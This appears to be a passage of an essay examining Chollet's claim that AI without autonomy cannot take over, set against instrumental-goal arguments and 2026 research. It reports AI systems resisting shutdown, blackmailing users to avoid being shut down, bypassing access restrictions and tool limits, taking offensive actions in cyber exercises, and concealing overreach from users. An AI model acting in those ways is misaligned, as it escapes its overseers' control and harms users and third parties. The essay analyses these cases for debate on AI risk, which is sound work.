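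Later that year, AI helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem in the theory of networks. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

Mathematics meets both of Chollet's conditions, since a model can read a great deal of it and people or software can check a proof. But these new proofs fit badly with his 2022 essay, in which automation depended on people who wrote the rules or supplied the examples. Nobody could have supplied an example of a proof that nobody had found, and supplying a way to check a proof is much less than supplying the proof. If finding such a proof counts as automation because "proving theorems" is a known task, then automation includes much of what we normally call discovery.

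According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team makes a similar distinction after this year's results. It says AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalized them, and gives Alpöge's proof as an example. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, the ability to create new ideas rather than just apply known ones.

Testing for invention changes the purpose of ARC Prize's tests. In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Inventing new ideas is not obviously easy for ordinary people. If ARC Prize has to test for invention to find a gap between people and AI, the gap it set out to measure may have mostly closed, at least in puzzles and games.

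The gap is easier to see in real work than in puzzles. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 65% in Epoch's evaluation.

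ARC Prize also cautions that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals, and it does not call Astra AGI. In several domains, the best systems now appear to have reached broad generalization, a level on Chollet's scale that his essay omits. They have not shown the extreme generalization he attributes to people.

Chollet has shortened his forecast for AGI. He used to expect it in about ten years, cut that to about five after models like o3 appeared, and has since named the early 2030s. News outlets in 2026 repeated his remark that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, but he made it in June 2024, six months before o3, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was complaining that OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their research and that language models were crowding out other ideas.

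## Would AI without autonomy be safe from takeover?

Chollet's 2022 essay contains an argument that AI will not take over, meaning that AI systems will not gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. He does not number his premises, but they come to this:

1. An AI system could take over only if it had a will of its own and could handle situations its makers did not foresee.
2. Current AI is cognitive automation, which has neither a will nor that ability.
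3. Automation carried further is still automation.
4. So the current path of AI development does not lead to takeover.

Chollet implies the first premise without arguing for it. He says people fear agents that pursue their own goals, and he considers that fear answered once he has explained that AI is not such an agent. The requirement about unforeseen situations is reasonable, since people would resist a takeover in ways nobody could list in advance.

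Chollet supports the third premise by claiming that a fitted curve cannot go beyond its data, but the results of 2026 have weakened that claim. He also compares automation to clocks, which do not become time machines however good they get. The comparison illustrates his belief but does not support it, because it assumes that automation cannot become autonomy, which his critics dispute.

Chollet's conclusion is also limited to "current AI technology", which he tells readers not to expect to develop a will. Even if his argument is sound, it doesn't cover the different technology he is trying to build to replace current systems, and he now expects AGI by the early 2030s.

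### Where the goals come from

Chollet's description of intelligence in later interviews suggests a second argument. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared intelligence to the pathfinding algorithm in a strategy game, which plots a route across a map that the player has only partly explored. "Once you set a goal, it will tell you how to get there optimally," he said. On this view, the goal comes from outside, and greater intelligence doesn't make a system more likely to choose its own goals.

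Chollet does not share the apocalyptic concerns of some AI researchers, according to the notes for MLST's November 2024 podcast interview, *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence*. He argues in the interview that intelligence is a tool for turning information into useful models, and that what matters is how people use it.

This argument is better than the one in the essay, because it does not depend on AI failing at anything. It would also apply to the AGI that Chollet wants to build. But it does not show that a system with an assigned goal is safe.

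Few critics have responded directly to Chollet's automation claim. Patel questioned him about it at length, but mostly about whether language models could do people's jobs or become AGI. The best-known reply to Chollet on AI risk is about one of his older essays. The other objections are general arguments about AI that apply to his premises.

### Assigned goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that an assigned goal can be enough to make an AI system dangerous. Suppose a company tells a system that is good at planning to keep the company's website online. The system can't protect the site if someone switches it off, so plans in which it stays on will tend to work better. Getting spare servers would also help, as would stopping the administrators from changing its instructions, because new instructions might lead it to let the site go down.

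These smaller goals follow from the goal the system already has, and many other goals would lead to the same ones. Nobody assigned them, and the system can pursue them without any desire to live. Bostrom calls them instrumental because they are means to something else. If he is right, the first premise is false, and takeover does not require motivational autonomy.

The objection fits Chollet's own picture of intelligence as a pathfinding algorithm, since such an algorithm goes around obstacles. If a person with an off switch could stop the system from reaching its goal, the best route may go around that person, unless whoever set the goal ruled this out.

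Chollet has worried about something similar on a smaller scale. According to a Summify summary of a 2019 interview, he fears that social media recommender systems, which companies design to maximize engagement, can exploit human psychology and perhaps control mass opinion. A recommender can do this without any intent to manipulate, because manipulation happens to raise its score. Chollet's remedy is to let users choose the objective, for example learning instead of engagement. That would help when the objective is bad, but in the website example the objective is good from the start.

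Chollet's best reply would use the other half of his first premise. An automaton could easily work out that staying switched on is useful, but to stay on while people notice and respond, it would have to adapt to whatever they do. One that resisted its administrators without being able to adapt would be a nuisance only until somebody switched it off. This reply was strong in 2022 but is weaker now that systems can work out unfamiliar games as efficiently as people, although their poor results in Epoch AI's tests of real research still support it.

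Chollet could add that most tasks end, so a model that has to fix one bug has little use for extra servers next week. That makes large-scale resource gathering less likely, but it does not prevent a model from overstepping its limits to fix the bug.

### Unintended actions in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish cases of this. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged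 that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

The tasks were harmless. They included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, when a model that cannot finish a task within its limits looks for a way around them instead of stopping. It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people give models vague tasks every day. Anthropic switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

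Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than some earlier ones, in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic called this behavior misaligned. It also found that the models had always been trying to solve the exercise they were given, that some had tried to stop, and that none had tried to coordinate with other agents.

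Chollet's supporters can describe all this as faulty automation. People set the goal, nobody specified the limits well enough, and the software did what it could to complete the task. A navigation app that sends a truck over a weak bridge has no will, and the remedy is better engineering. Anthropic's view that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures fits this reading.

Critics can point out that nobody asked the models to take the intermediate steps. Treating a restriction as an obstacle is a small-scale example of what the argument about instrumental goals predicts. News coverage also tended to describe the models as agents with intentions, as in the headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*.

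Both readings fit because the systems were given their goals but chose how to pursue them. Chollet classifies a system by where its final goal came from, so he would still consider these systems tools. Critics care about what a system will do to reach its goal, and on that question the cases support them. In the Mythos 5 test, ignorance of the possible harm cannot fully explain the model's behavior, since the model had acknowledged it.

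Some other evidence looks more like AI agents having a will of their own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and acted to conceal its actions or avoid detection. The list includes only known incidents and doesn't measure how common they are. An innocent-sounding explanation for the concealment is that an agent cannot finish its task if people catch it.

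Avoiding shutdown is closer to the popular fear. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from the previous year in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, behaved harmfully. In some scenarios a model blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Chollet could reply that a model is a curve fitted to human writing, which includes many stories about creations that turn on their makers, so researchers who set up such a story should expect the model to continue it. That may well explain some of the behavior, but it would not make a model safe to use in a situation that resembled the story.

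A model would show better evidence of a will if it pursued the same unassigned goal across many unrelated tasks, even at the expense of those tasks. Anthropic concluded in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that its models had no dangerous and coherent goals of that kind, only limited misalignment that depended on context. It published the incidents with Mythos 5 months later, but even in those, the models stuck to their exercises.

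### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Some people who fear takeover expect AI to quickly become far more capable than people. In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), Chollet criticized the idea that an AI slightly smarter than a human would design a smarter one, which would design a smarter one still, until AI was far more intelligent than humans.

He objected that this treats intelligence as a property of a brain in isolation. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with assumptions about hands and eyes that no longer hold. People with extremely high IQs do not take over the world, and Chollet concludes that their circumstances limit them more than their brains do. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he had not encountered the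 right problem at the right time.

He also argued that self-improvement runs into bottlenecks. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. But Chollet told Fridman that science needs exponentially growing resources to make roughly steady progress. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the importance of discoveries from the past century or more and found no upward trend.

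Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Three of his answers are relevant to autonomy.

One concerns generality. Chollet had written that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since no method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it matters little in a world with regular patterns. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

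$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip is heads. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and its estimate approaches the coin's actual bias as flips accumulate. A program that assumes heads comes up 73% of the time does better only on coins with that bias. The rule is therefore more general without being universal. Yudkowsky thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same way, and that this is why people have walked on the moon. Chollet's 2019 paper largely incorporates this point, because it ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. To threaten people, a machine would need to be good at the problems people face, but not at every conceivable problem.

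Another answer draws on AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed all human players within days. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a machine could not learn scientific reasoning in a similar way. Chollet can reply that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practice it millions of times. Nobody can practice taking over the world like that. But an AI system can practice parts of it, such as breaking into computers, and software can check whether the attack worked.

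Chollet argues that civilization solves the big problems and that no individual could outdo it. In his remaining answer, Yudkowsky points to a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Adding more people helps less than we might expect, because they communicate slowly and often disagree. But chess is a very restricted contest, and Kasparov had learned it from the civilization his opponents belonged to.

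Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less about bottlenecks than their tone suggests. Chollet wrote that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does. Yudkowsky is right, but growth of a few percent a year is not an explosion. He also broadly agreed that scientific progress had recently been roughly linear, and blamed human bureaucracies, which a single AI would not have.

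*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a distinction similar to Chollet's, between an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems using things like tools. If most human power is techne, a clever machine would need access to our tools before it could do much. That was a substantial obstacle in 2017, but by 2026 companies were routinely connecting their models to the internet.

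The dispute also matters less to the risk of takeover than either side implies, because a takeover does not require an intelligence explosion. Systems that improved at a steady pace could still gain control if people kept handing them more of the economy and the military. Chollet allowed in his 2017 essay that civilization may one day produce "artificial brains with greater intelligence than that of a single human", though he expected this to take a very long time and the work of countless people.

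### AI that builds AI

The comparison with clocks also overlooks the fact that AI systems, unlike clocks, do research, including research on AI. If autonomy requires a new kind of design, automated researchers might find that design, and the third premise could then fail even if no curve-fitting system became autonomous on its own.

Chollet's recent writing makes this objection harder to dismiss. He and his colleagues set two conditions for automating a task, relevant knowledge and a way to check answers, and AI research at least partly meets them. The field has a vast technical literature, and a program can measure whether a change to a model improves its test score. ARC-AGI provides such a check for adaptability.

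How fast AI could improve itself depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls returns on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement a system gets by using its earlier gains to produce new ones. Suppose an AI improves its successor by 10 points on some scale. If each later gain is half the size of the one before, the total never passes 20 points. If each gain is a fifth larger than the one before, the tenth is worth about 52 points and the gains keep growing. Chollet's bottlenecks are a reason to expect shrinking gains, but they don't prove that gains will shrink, because the history of science covers only human researchers, who can't be copied a million times as a trained AI could be.

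Chollet gives a more specific reply in the Patel interview, where he says that memory is the easy part of a mind because it only takes more data, while the architecture of intelligence is hard and not obvious. Checking whether a new architecture works is much easier than thinking of one, and in Epoch AI's tests the models mostly reused existing ideas. This supports his view for now, but it is a claim about what today's systems can invent, and it could become outdated as quickly as his claims about puzzles did.

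Human researchers could also supply the missing design, and Chollet is trying to do so. The essay warns against expecting AI to become autonomous "suddenly", as if by accident, but somebody might make it autonomous on purpose.

### Obedient systems in human hands

Even if Chollet is right about everything so far, and AI only ever does what its owners want, a small group of people could use it to seize power. Humans would still be in control, so this would not be the kind of takeover his argument is about, but everyone outside the group might be no better off than if AI had taken over.

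An AI's obedience makes this danger worse. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. A government that could automate their work would depend on far fewer people. Chollet told Patel that memorization alone can automate almost anything as long as the situation does not change. Much of surveillance and censorship is routine enough to be automated this way.

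Chollet would probably agree with much of this. He has long worried about manipulation by the companies that control AI. In the 2022 essay he wrote that AI would not bring infinite wealth and power, and that its results would be proportionate to the investment. That limits what a lone fanatic could do, but a wealthy state can invest a great deal. He could add that people under an oppressive government keep finding new ways to resist, which automation would handle badly. That protection weakens as AI becomes more adaptable.

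Carl Franzen, a journalist, reached a similar position in September 2026, during a public argument over whether AI would cause human extinction. The argument followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, that the chance of this happening within ten years was more than 10%. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) replied that he worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Chollet's distinction is no reason to worry less about such misuse, since a tool with no will of its own cannot refuse to be used for harm.
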